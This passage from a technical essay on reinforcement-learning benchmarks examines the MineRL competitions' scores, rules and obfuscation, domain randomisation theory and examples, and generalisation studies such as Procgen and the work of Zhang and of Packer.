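Mao and colleagues divided the task by hand according to the order of the items. They knew that a wooden pickaxe takes at least three logs, so a controller that moved on to crafting after the first reward would get stuck. They divided the recordings at the smallest number of logs, and later of stones, that the next crafting steps required. The organisers allowed this because the team computed both numbers from the recordings. The team then trained the scheduler, the network that chooses among the five policies, on the divided recordings.

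The code needed no item names, but knowledge of Minecraft shaped its design. The policy for making a wooden pickaxe receives the inventory vector but not the image, and it can choose only actions that change the inventory. Mao and colleagues made both choices because crafting depends on what the player holds. Removing irrelevant inputs and actions for this reason is ordinary feature engineering and action shaping, so it is too strong to say that these were "completely prevented".

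Lin and colleagues divided the task into stages with a rule instead of by hand, treating every reward as the end of a skill. They made a skill its own stage if its reward took a long time to reach, and merged neighbouring skills whose rewards came quickly. They also clustered the actions separately for each stage, so that thousands of frames of walking wouldn't keep crafting commands from getting their own clusters.

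To learn how to make a wooden pickaxe, their program went through each recording and listed the actions that changed the player's state, in order of first appearance. It kept only the recordings with the most common list. Ten policies then learned from different parts of those recordings and voted on each action. The program recovered much the same information as a handwritten crafting script, but it could do so again under a new embedding or in another game with similar recordings.

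X3's method is therefore more general than HelloWorld's, though people still made many of the decisions, including which learning method to use at each stage and how many clusters to set. While the agent learned to chop trees, it also received increasing rewards as it approached states that had brought reward. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for 2021 prohibited changes to the reward that relied on hand-written functions of the state. Lin and colleagues don't explain how the program measured the agent's progress towards those states, so it is unclear whether this change broke the rule. The organisers checked the entries' code and left X3 in first place.

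The part of SEIHAI that earned the most points used no trained policy. To make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, the agent picked at random from a few crafting actions until the right ones came up. Mao and colleagues' breakdown of the final 200 episodes implies that these two items earned about 19.8 of the agent's 39.55 points. The agent had to complete the earlier stages first, and the random choice worked only because the team had already isolated the few actions that mattered.

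It is harder to say how much using stages contributed. The 2021 team JBR_HSE split each recording into equal time segments, ignoring rewards and items, and trained an imitation policy on each segment. It scored 10.33 against X3's 76.97, but the two entries differed in many other ways. Lin and colleagues removed three of their techniques one at a time and found that the image technique and the voting policies mattered most, but they didn't test the division into stages.

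WinOrGoHome started from NoActionWasted's 2020 method, which had scored 12.79, and reached 22.97 with four changes. The team added the reward to the input, gave more weight to frames with large inventory changes, trained on an extra prediction task, and gradually lowered the learning rate. Its account doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

### Scores from 2019 to 2021

These are the six best final-round scores each year. The 2020 column leaves out an entry that the organisers later disqualified.

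| Place | 2019, readable labels | 2020, obfuscated | 2021, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.61 | 39.55 | 76.97 |
| 2 | 42.41 | 13.29 | 22.97 |
| 3 | 40.80 | 12.79 | 14.35 |
| 4 | 23.81 | 5.16 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 17.90 | 2.49 | 8.84 |
| 6 | 15.19 | 1.97 | 6.25 |
| Average | 33.6 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The 2021 column follows the organisers' report. Lin and colleagues also list a team called MCAgent with a score of 18.98, which would put it third. No agent found a diamond in any of these final rounds.

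Guss and colleagues' report on the 2020 competition names a winner other than HelloWorld, with 72.51 points. Kanervisto and colleagues state in a footnote to their report on the 2021 competition that the organisers retroactively disqualified that team for breaking the rules, but they give no details. The disqualification made HelloWorld's 39.55 the best score of 2020.

The disqualification also changes a result that Guss and colleagues report as a success. They give the average of the top nine competitors as 8.13 in Round 1 and 16.42 in Round 2, when the organisers retrained every entry in an altered game. Only seven teams scored above zero in Round 2, so the published average includes two zeros:

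$$\frac{72.51 + 39.55 + 13.29 + 12.79 + 5.16 + 2.49 + 1.97}{9} \approx 16.42.$$

Without the disqualified entry, the average over nine places is

$$\frac{75.25}{9} \approx 8.36.$$

The apparent doubling almost disappears. If we also remove the disqualified team from Round 1 and move the tenth team up, that round's average falls to about 7.8, and the rise is still small.

HelloWorld accounts for all of that rise. Its score went from 19.84 to 39.55, but the team had added policies for the furnace, the stone pickaxe and iron ore between the rounds. Its Round 1 agent had policies only for the rewards up to stone, and counting just those rewards, the final entry averaged about 15.2. NoActionWasted fell from 16.48 to 12.79, while michal_opanowicz rose from 9.29 to 13.29. The corrected scores therefore provide no evidence that entries generally did better in the altered game.

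### Why scores fell after 2019

The best score fell by 22 points between 2019 and 2020, and the average of the top six fell by almost two thirds. The loss of shortcuts to obfuscation may explain some of the drop, but not necessarily all of it. According to Milani and colleagues, all nine of the top teams in 2019 had shortened the list of actions. With the new labels, entrants could no longer choose which actions to keep by what they meant.

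But in 2020 the organisers also changed the written rules to prohibit pruning actions by hand, which they had allowed in 2019, so the scores don't show the separate effects of the embedding and the prohibition.

The embedding also made learning harder. It can place related situations far apart, and it led teams to use clusters that might omit an essential action. A general method could therefore lose points even if it used no shortcuts.

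Other conditions also changed between 2019 and 2020. The organisers cut the training time for each final entry from six days to four and raised the number of test episodes from 100 to 200. The teams were mostly different, and although more took part in 2020, they made fewer submissions, which Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic.

NoActionWasted, which built on the 2019 entry of the team i4DS, offers the closest thing to a comparison within one team. The score fell from 40.80 to 12.79, a larger drop than between the two winners. But NoActionWasted had some new members and methods, and it isn't clear how much practice in the game its scored version had. Guss and colleagues list it in the track that allowed none, but they also describe how it refined its agent by reinforcement learning.

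Chance contributes to the differences in score. In their work on behavioural cloning, Kanervisto and colleagues found that their 2019 entry's performance varied significantly depending on when they stopped training. MichalOp expects the same training code to produce average scores of about 11 to 16, a range that covers both second and third place in 2020.

In 2021, with the labels still obfuscated, X3 scored 15 points more than the best entry of 2019, so high scores were still possible under obfuscation. Some of the drop in 2020 may have occurred because teams were new to the format. Lin and colleagues report that their agent scored over 100 in their own tests, which used an older version of the MineRL software, and they attribute the lower official score to the update. If they are right, a routine software change lowered the score by about as much as the gap between the winners of 2019 and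 2020.

### Reading the code by hand

In 2019, a committee took longer than expected to check entrants' code. The organisers hoped that stronger technical restrictions would reduce this work, but they still needed people to do it. AIcrowd's 2020 rules provided for inspecting the code of the highest-scoring entries after Round 1. In 2021, Kanervisto and colleagues checked the training and evaluation code by hand in both rounds. They asked teams about doubtful cases and disqualified teams that had broken the rules, though teams could appeal.

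The embedding covered only the action and inventory labels, so several prohibited shortcuts remained easy to write. An entrant could switch policies when the reward total reached 35, run an edge detector on the image, or add a bonus when a patch of the screen looked like a tree. Retraining the code would preserve all of these. The new textures might defeat a test for a particular colour, but they wouldn't affect the policy switch, because the organisers kept the same reward table.

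Reviewers can't detect such rules from scores either. A policy may change its behaviour at 35 points because a network learned to do so or because someone hard-coded the number, and a reviewer has to read the program to find out which. Whatever competition rule the disqualified 2020 entry broke, it had still come first after retraining in the altered game with a new embedding.

A contest can avoid having to check entries for hand-written knowledge by allowing it. The MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, asks human judges to rate how well agents carry out tasks that have no programmed reward. Under the second-year rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, entrants may use hard-coded rules to move the player and computer vision to detect objects. However, a good rating may again reflect what the entrant knows about Minecraft.

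## Randomising textures and dynamics

The MineRL embedding disguised the inventory and the actions, but entrants still knew what trees look like and how the game behaves. For the final round, the organisers therefore changed the game too, using a method from robotics called domain randomisation. Because no simulator copies a real machine exactly, robotics researchers train a policy in many simulated worlds that differ in lighting, friction or other properties, and hope that the real world lies within the range the policy has learned to handle.

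### One policy for many worlds

Let $\xi$ stand for all the properties that vary, such as the colour of a table and the weight of a box. The designer chooses a probability distribution $\nu$ over these properties. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new $\xi$ from $\nu$ and builds a world with those properties, but doesn't tell the agent what it drew. If $V_\pi^{\xi}(s_0)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in that world, the aim is to find the policy with the best average:

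$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\big[V_\pi^{\xi}(s_0)\big].$$

The distribution resembles the generalised environments of Whiteson and colleagues, but their agents learned afresh in each environment, while here one policy is used in all of them. Because the objective is an average over environments, the best policy may still do badly in a few.

Domain randomisation trains an agent by showing it the variation thousands of times. When a benchmark uses it as a safeguard, the variation must be hidden from entrants until the evaluation, because nobody can write a rule for textures they have never seen. The variation also needs to break the particular shortcuts entrants are likely to write, rather than cover the real world as it must for a robot.

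MineRL retrained each entry in the altered game, so only the team's hand-written code could not adapt to the new textures. A colour mask written to detect brown tree trunks would fail if the trunks turned blue, but a network would learn to detect blue trunks during retraining.

### Why new dynamics can require memory

Changing textures alters what the agent observes in each state but not what its actions do. If a tree turns blue, chopping it is still the right move. A policy that recognises trees in either colour can therefore be optimal in both versions of the game without using memory. The exception is a texture pack that makes different things, such as lava and water, look alike, because the agent then loses information.

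Random textures also push a network towards cues that stay the same. Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, describe a similar effect from Minecraft's natural variety, where trunks differ between trees but crowns look the same. Their agent looked for crowns from a distance and trunks close up, which they consider a more general strategy than relying on trunks alone. But the agent would lose the crown cue if a texture pack redrew the leaves.

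Changing the dynamics alters the transition probabilities, so the best action in a state may change too. Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor that looks the same everywhere. It earns 1 point for each step towards the exit and loses 1 for each step away. It has two buttons and ten moves. In the normal world, button A moves it towards the exit and button B moves it away. In the reversed world, the buttons are swapped. Each world is equally likely, and the agent can't see which one it is in.

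| Policy | Normal world | Reversed world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Press A or B at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press A once, then keep it or switch | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Press the right button from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No policy without memory can average more than 0 across the two worlds. If it presses A with probability $p$ at every step, its expected score is $10(2p-1)$ in the normal world and the negative of that in the reversed one. An agent that remembers its last button and the resulting reward can identify the world after one press. In the reversed world, that first press leaves it 2 points below the maximum score, however long the episode lasts. Over 1,000 moves, it averages 999 points, compared with 0 for the policy without memory.

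Noise makes the test longer. If each button works as described only 60% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the agent needs about 65 presses to identify the world with 95% confidence.

The agent needs memory only if the world can change between episodes. In a retraining evaluation like MineRL's, the organisers could reverse a control permanently, and the algorithm would learn the new effect during training.

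### From simulated to real robots

The early robotics work randomised images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like another variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even when there were distracting objects in the scene or the target was partly hidden. The researchers then used it to guide a robot grasping objects in clutter.

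Tobin and colleagues believed their 2017 network was the first trained only on simulated colour images, with no pretraining on real ones, to transfer to robotic control. But Sadeghi and Levine had already trained controllers for a small drone in 2016, also using only simulated images that were heavily randomised. The 2017 network recognised objects but did not choose actions, so its success shows that random textures can prepare a robot's vision, but not whether a policy can cope with unfamiliar physics.

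According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng and colleagues' *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained recurrent policies, which carry information from one step to the next, in simulations with varying dynamics. The policies were then run directly on a physical robot, which performed well at pushing an object.

In 2018 OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand that turns an object in its fingers. The simulation varied the object's appearance as well as physical properties such as surface friction and joint damping. OpenAI trained the policy, which again had a memory, entirely in simulation and then transferred it to the physical hand. For the hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, the training program widened the randomisation ranges automatically, so nobody had to fix them in advance.

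It is unclear how much randomisation contributed to some of these successes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, note that engineers usually build an accurate simulator and calibrate it against the physical system before randomising. A policy might then transfer well partly because the simulator was already close to reality. The pushing robot is stronger evidence that randomisation itself helps, because Peng and colleagues did not calibrate their simulator.

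### What theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues measure the cost of training in random worlds by the sim-to-real gap. This is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy for the real world and that of the policy trained in simulation:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V_*^{\text{real}}(s_0) - V_\pi^{\text{real}}(s_0).$$

Their main results concern $M$ simulated worlds and episodes of $H$ steps, and rest on these assumptions:

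- One of the simulated worlds matches the real one exactly.
- Training draws all the worlds equally often and finds the policy with the best possible average. That policy may use its whole history.
- In every world, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it chooses its actions well.

The gap is then at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The worst possible gap grows in proportion to $H$, but this bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer, because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns about its world. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so some growth with $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

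The guarantee improves if the worlds are easy to tell apart. Suppose that for any two worlds there is some state and action whose outcome probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. With $S$ states, the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

which barely grows with the length of the episode. In the corridor, reversing a reliable button gives $\delta = 2$, the largest possible value. With the buttons that work 60% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.4.

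The third assumption matters because some tests are irreversible. An agent that learns the ground isn't solid by falling into a pit can't use that knowledge. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The assumption fails in Minecraft, since an agent that dies in ObtainDiamond can't return to any earlier state.

The factor $M$ in these bounds comes from a short argument. Suppose that some policy loses at most $C$ points in every world.

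1. The policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average reward, so it also has the lowest average gap. Its average gap is therefore at most $C$.
2. The gaps in all $M$ worlds then add up to at most $MC$.
3. No gap is negative, because no policy beats the best one for its world. The gap in the real world can therefore be at most $MC$.

In the worst case, the policy performs perfectly in every simulated world except the one that matches reality. Each world the designer adds gives that one less weight in the average.

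The numerical guarantee is weak for realistic problems. With ten worlds, $D = 10$, an episode of 18,000 steps, as in ObtainDiamond, and at most 1 point per step, the policy can lose at most 18,000 points. If the constant hidden in the bound is 1, the bound is about 148,000 points. The theory explains why memory helps and why long episodes are easier, but it can't predict how well a particular robot or game agent will do.

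### Choosing what to vary and how much

The designer has to choose which properties to vary and over what range. An example shows how this can go wrong. A car has to pick a speed for a bend before it can test the road. Grip here means the highest safe speed. The car earns points equal to its speed if it stays on the road and loses 20 points if it skids off. The real road has a grip of 10.

If the simulated grip is equally likely to take any value from $a$ to $b$, a speed $v$ within that range earns on average

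$$\frac{v(b-v) - 20(v-a)}{b-a}.$$

For the ranges below, this average falls as $v$ rises above $a$, so the best policy in training is to drive at $v = a$, the lowest simulated grip.

| Simulated grip | Speed learned | Points on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| From 11 to 13 | 11 | −20 |
| From 8 to 12 | 8 | 8 |
| From 2 to 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 12, with random car colours | 12 | −20 |

The range from 11 to 13 is too narrow to include the real road, so the car skids. The range from 2 to 18 includes it, but the policy becomes so cautious that it gets a quarter of the reward it gets with the range from 8 to 12. Randomising colours doesn't help, because colour doesn't affect whether the car skids. If the car could brake gently before the bend and remember how the road responded, a wide range would reduce its reward much less.

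Wide ranges also weaken the theoretical guarantee. When the properties vary continuously, Chen and colleagues' bound grows in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If we draw ten independent properties uniformly from their ranges, doubling every range's width divides that probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

Too much variation can also hurt visual learning. For their 2019 MineRL entry, Kanervisto and colleagues randomly changed the contrast, brightness and hue of the training images, added noise, and flipped some images. A person could see the changes, but they didn't hide anything in the picture. During the competition, the team cut the colour changes to a fifth of their original strength and the noise to a quarter, and the agent consistently improved.

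In a later test with the original strengths, the agent scored 6.0, well below the three comparison runs. The team also tried the possible combinations of changes, and all scored below 8 except the one that changed only the brightness, which scored 11.5. Stopping the training at a different moment could move a score from 9.5 to 13.1, so the results are too noisy to rank the individual changes. They still suggest that a designer can't judge a safe amount of variation by eye.

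One way to choose the ranges is to fit them to data from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study this approach. It starts from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. It then looks for the distribution $p$ over simulator settings that makes the recordings most likely:

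$$\max_{p} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

For example, if a recorded box slides further than most simulated boxes, the fitted distribution shifts towards lower friction. The agent then trains in simulations drawn from that distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the true settings, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and the recordings contain enough information to identify the settings. Recordings in which nothing slides, for instance, may contain little information about friction. The variance of the fitted distribution shrinks to zero, so in the limit the agent trains in a single world. On this account, randomisation is mainly a way of coping with missing data.

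Earlier experiments support this. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, a 2023 method that fits the distribution in this way, transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform randomisation and two other data-based methods. They describe domain randomisation as one of the most widely used ways to transfer policies from simulation, but add that performance still drops noticeably in unstructured environments.

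Benchmark organisers can't use this method to stop shortcuts, because it needs data from the world where the agent will be tested. Entrants who had that data before the evaluation could fit their code to it too.

### What MineRL changed in the final round

Guss and colleagues planned an altered game in their 2019 proposal, but accounts of the changes the organisers made that year differ slightly.

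| Part of the game | Final round of 2019 | Final round of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | A new texture pack | Remapped |
| Actions | Perturbed, with labels that still had readable meanings | Effects randomised, with a new embedding |
| Game dynamics | Changed, according to the 2020 report; the 2019 retrospective doesn't list this | Changed |

In 2019 the teams also received a second texture pack. Milani and colleagues explain that teams could use it to check whether their methods worked with unfamiliar textures before submitting any code.

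In the final round, the terrain varied between episodes, but every agent trained and played with the same new texture pack, so the round amounted to one draw from a distribution of possible games. With a single draw, a shortcut can still work by luck, for example if the new tree trunks are also brown. Whiteson and colleagues, by contrast, ran each of their agents in 100 new environments.

### The sub-policies of 2019

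Guss and colleagues concede in their report on the 2020 contest that the altered game hadn't stopped participants from using "small, shaped subpolicies" the year before. Descriptions of the 2019 entries show several ways in which teams built knowledge of the actions into their agents:

- CraftRL, which came fourth, combined basic actions into longer ones and trained a controller to choose between them.
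- i4DS, which came third, gave the parts of its network that choose crafting and smelting actions their own view of the inventory. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, report that this raised the average score after imitation from 10.3 to 16.2. They also deleted sneaking and sprinting from the recordings and limited camera turns to 30 degrees at a time.
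- Kanervisto and colleagues' agent did nothing whenever its network chose to craft an axe or put away the item in its hand. This kept it from accidentally putting away a pickaxe it needed.

The winning team, CDS (Skrynnik and colleagues), also used a hierarchy of policies. In an improved version of their entry, they trained one sub-policy for each item. Their program extracted the order and number of items from the recordings: six logs, 24 planks, a crafting table, four sticks, a wooden pickaxe, and so on. They then gave each sub-policy the crafting actions that served its goal.

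This version averaged 74 points, compared with 58 for the original winning method, which the team had retrained without the competition's limits on time and practice. When the team also adjusted the order of the items by hand, the average rose to 104, and the agent found one diamond in 1,000 episodes. The team ran these tests outside the competition, so the results don't show how well the improved version would have performed in the altered game.

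New textures don't affect any of these techniques. The perturbed actions should have been a bigger obstacle, but a program could still find the right command by its label. Guss and colleagues say the sub-policies were not robust to domain shifts, but the changes in the final round were evidently too small to stop teams from using them.

The scores also give no clear sign that the altered game penalised such techniques. Six teams finished in the top nine in both rounds of 2019.

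| Team | Round 1 | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 |
| mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 |
| i4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 |
| CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 |
| UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 |
| TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 |
| Average | 25.5 | 33.6 |

Three teams improved and three got worse. The teams could change their code between the rounds, as Kanervisto and colleagues did when competing as UEFDRL, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the new textures and actions. Milani and colleagues report that the average of the nine best teams fell from 31.77 to 25.84, but the final nine did not include the three leaders of Round 1.

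Milani and colleagues concluded that the new textures had been effective, but that teams still put a lot of effort into shaping the actions. For the next contest, they proposed removing the labels and randomly reassigning the actions one to one during evaluation. Guss and colleagues replaced this plan with the embedding in their 2020 proposal.

More drastic changes to the dynamics could have invalidated knowledge that the embedding left usable, such as the order of the items. If a pickaxe required stone before wood, a hand-designed sequence of stages would fail. But the people in the recordings had played by the old rules, so an agent that imitated them would learn the wrong order too.

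## Whether trained policies survive a change of environment

MineRL's final round changed the textures, the game's dynamics and the action codes, and some entries still scored well. In their report on the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues describe those entries as "robust to domain-shift". A reader could easily conclude that the contest produced trained agents that can cope with change. That conclusion needs four premises:

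1. Designers can't write knowledge of Minecraft into their agents. This is only partly true, because teams could still use the reward totals, the image and the order of the items.
2. A high score therefore comes from learning. Much of it does, but a network can learn shortcuts of its own, and hiding labels from people doesn't prevent that.
3. An entry that scores well in the altered game has learned something that survives the alteration. This doesn't follow, because the organisers trained every entry again from scratch in the altered game. No policy from Round 1 ever played in Round 2.
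4. Whatever survives that alteration will also survive a move to a different game. The contest provides no evidence for this, because both versions were Minecraft.

### Algorithm transfer and policy transfer

Let $L(E)$ be the policy that learning algorithm $L$ produces in environment $E$, and let $V_{E'}(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ in a changed environment $E'$. A retraining evaluation and a zero-shot test measure different quantities:

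$$\text{retraining: } V_{E'}\big(L(E')\big), \qquad \text{zero-shot: } V_{E'}\big(L(E)\big).$$

A learning algorithm can still get the highest possible score after its environment changes, while a policy it trained before the change gets the lowest. In the corridor with two buttons and ten moves, a simple learner without memory learns that button A leads to the exit and scores 10. If someone swaps the buttons and retrains the learner, it learns to use button B and scores 10 again. If someone swaps the buttons but keeps the old policy, the policy walks the wrong way and scores −10.

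MineRL's new embedding made the zero-shot test almost impossible to pass. When the embedding changes between training and testing, a policy fails unless it can infer the new one during the test, however well it had learned to play Minecraft.

Guss and colleagues were mainly interested in algorithms. The second game they proposed as a next step would have been a much harder test of the algorithms, but it would not have tested the trained policies, because it would also have involved retraining.

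### Noise that fails to expose memorisation

Testing whether a policy transfers requires an environment that differs from the training environment in the right way. Atari researchers learned this from a program called Brute, which searches for a good fixed sequence of actions without using the screen. It once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to their tests, either by starting the agent from different positions or by using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose.

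*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) examined whether such randomness also exposes neural networks that have memorised their training levels. Agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects that gave positive rewards and avoiding those that gave negative ones. The highest possible total reward was always 2.1. A seed number determined each maze, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set of mazes and test them on others.

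They also made a version in which memorising was the only way to do well. In each training maze, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed. The table shows the average of the three best agents with convolutional networks in the simplest type of maze.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
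|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups score perfectly in training, but their scores in new mazes range from complete failure to perfect. When the rewards are random, the networks can memorise up to 1,000 mazes almost without loss.

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that failed in new mazes still scored highly in these tests. An occasional wrong step leaves the agent close to where it would have been, and the networks could recover from such small deviations. Sticky actions can therefore detect a program like Brute, which can't react to anything, but not a network that has memorised ten mazes. Adding the same randomness during training only slightly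 improved scores in new mazes.

Building general knowledge into a network can also help its policies transfer. After training on 100 mazes, agents with convolutional networks averaged 1.2 in new mazes, compared with 0.9 for agents with fully connected networks. Convolutional filters treat an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits a maze where an object's value doesn't depend on its position. A larger convolutional network memorised random rewards better than the fully connected one and still did better in new mazes, so its advantage didn't come from a limited memory.

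### Plain algorithms against specialised ones

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared two algorithms meant to produce policies that cope with change, EPOpt and RL², with the plain algorithms they build on, A2C and PPO. EPOpt updates the policy mostly from the worst 10% of episodes, to focus training on the environments where the agent does worst. RL² gives the policy a memory of its recent actions and rewards so that it can identify which environment it is in.

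The comparison used six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged robot run. Each task had three versions. In the fixed version, the physical properties never changed. In the random version, they varied around their usual values, and in the extreme version, they lay outside that range. For instance, the running robot's joint friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

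The scores are percentages of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks. The last column combines three cases in which the test version differed from the training version: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. The RL² agents used a recurrent network, and the others used a simple feed-forward one.

| Algorithm | Trained and tested on fixed | Trained and tested on random | Tested on a different version |
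|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in every column, so Packer and colleagues' conclusion that the plain algorithms generalise better is too simple. The advantage came from the three tasks with continuous controls, and EPOpt with PPO did worse than plain PPO on the other three. The other specialised combinations often failed to learn even the fixed tasks, so their low scores mostly show how hard they were to train.

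Training A2C on varied physics, without any special method, gave a policy that handled similar variation almost as well as the fixed task. Success was much less reliable outside the training range. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO succeeded in 85.5% of episodes in the fixed version, 39.7% in the random version after training on it, and 10.4% across mismatched training and test versions. The size of such drops depends on the ranges, which the researchers chose so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one.

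RL² should have had an advantage, since a policy with memory can adapt to new dynamics. The advantage appeared on only one task, swinging a pendulum upright, where RL² with A2C succeeded in 99.8% of random episodes and 81.8% across mismatched versions of the task.

### How many levels close the gap

Video games offer another way to vary a test, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers need. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for this purpose. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The program generates each level from a seed number, so researchers can control exactly how many levels an agent trains on.

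*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to a collection of sixteen games called Procgen. A program chooses each level's layout, artwork and background, and where and when objects appear. The researchers trained PPO agents for 200 million steps in each game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels.

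Agents overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. When agents trained on fewer levels had similar scores on both, it was sometimes because they played badly on both. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach the agent skills it needs for harder ones.

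The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on level one, and an agent moved on only after completing a level, much as in a classic Atari game. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers switched to random levels, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over, a failure that could not have been predicted from their training scores.

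MineRL was a fairly good test of whether policies transfer to new landscapes, because its agents played in newly generated worlds and couldn't succeed by memorising where the trees were. A policy that transfers in this way can still fail when the rules of the environment change.

### Hidden games in the Procgen competition

The 2020 Procgen competition tested both kinds of transfer. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers added four games that entrants never saw: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Entrants could not train on these games in advance, so they submitted training code, which the organisers ran separately on each game.

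Agents could train for at most 8 million steps, as in MineRL, and for no more than two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalisation track, each agent could train on only 200 levels of a game before the organisers tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen levels. An entry therefore needed an algorithm that could learn an unfamiliar game and produce a policy that could cope with unfamiliar levels of that game.

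All the games used the same interface, with 15 actions and an image of 64 by 64 pixels, so the organisers could switch games without an embedding. An entrant who knew what every action did in the sixteen public games could still have no script for Hovercraft, which was not one of them.

Mohanty and colleagues contrast this with MineRL, which they say tested whether an algorithm tolerates a domain shift, "as opposed to true generalization across a task distribution". The hidden games support that distinction, but the published scores do not show how well entries did on them.

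Ten teams reached the final evaluation on all twenty games. The scores below run from about 0 to 1, where 1 is close to the best possible result. The sample-efficiency track had the same step limit but no limit on levels. The organisers trained each entry three times per track and kept the best result.

| Team | Generalisation, 200 levels | Sample efficiency, unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 | 0.768 |
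| MSRL | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Alpha | 0.519 | 0.707 |
| ttom | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Gamma | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| zero | 0.470 | 0.643 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Paseul | 0.396 | 0.585 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Organisers' baseline (PPO) | 0.200 | 0.370 |

The four hidden games, out of twenty, make up only a fifth of the final average. An agent that scored perfectly on the public games and zero on the hidden ones would average 0.8, more than any team did. The final averages therefore can't establish that an algorithm transferred to the hidden games. Earlier rounds gave hidden games half the weight, so an entry that failed on all of them would have struggled to qualify, but this is only indirect evidence of transfer.

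The effect of limiting the levels is clearer. The ten teams averaged 0.477 with 200 levels and 0.685 with unlimited levels, and every team did worse with the limit. The correlation between the teams' rankings for sample efficiency and generalisation is only about 0.3. Joao Schapke came second for sample efficiency and eighth for generalisation, while MSRL came seventh for sample efficiency and second for generalisation. Teams could submit different code to each track, which may explain part of the difference, but a fast learner evidently doesn't always produce a policy that transfers well.

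MSRL used ordinary PPO with carefully tuned settings and a penalty on large network weights. As in the study by Packer and colleagues, a plain algorithm outperformed many that were more elaborate. Most finalists also tuned their settings extensively, and the winner penalised inaction by 0.1, minor reward shaping that MineRL's rules might have excluded. Hidden games prevented teams from tuning to a known test game, but general knowledge of what such games reward could still help.

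### HackAtari's simplified games

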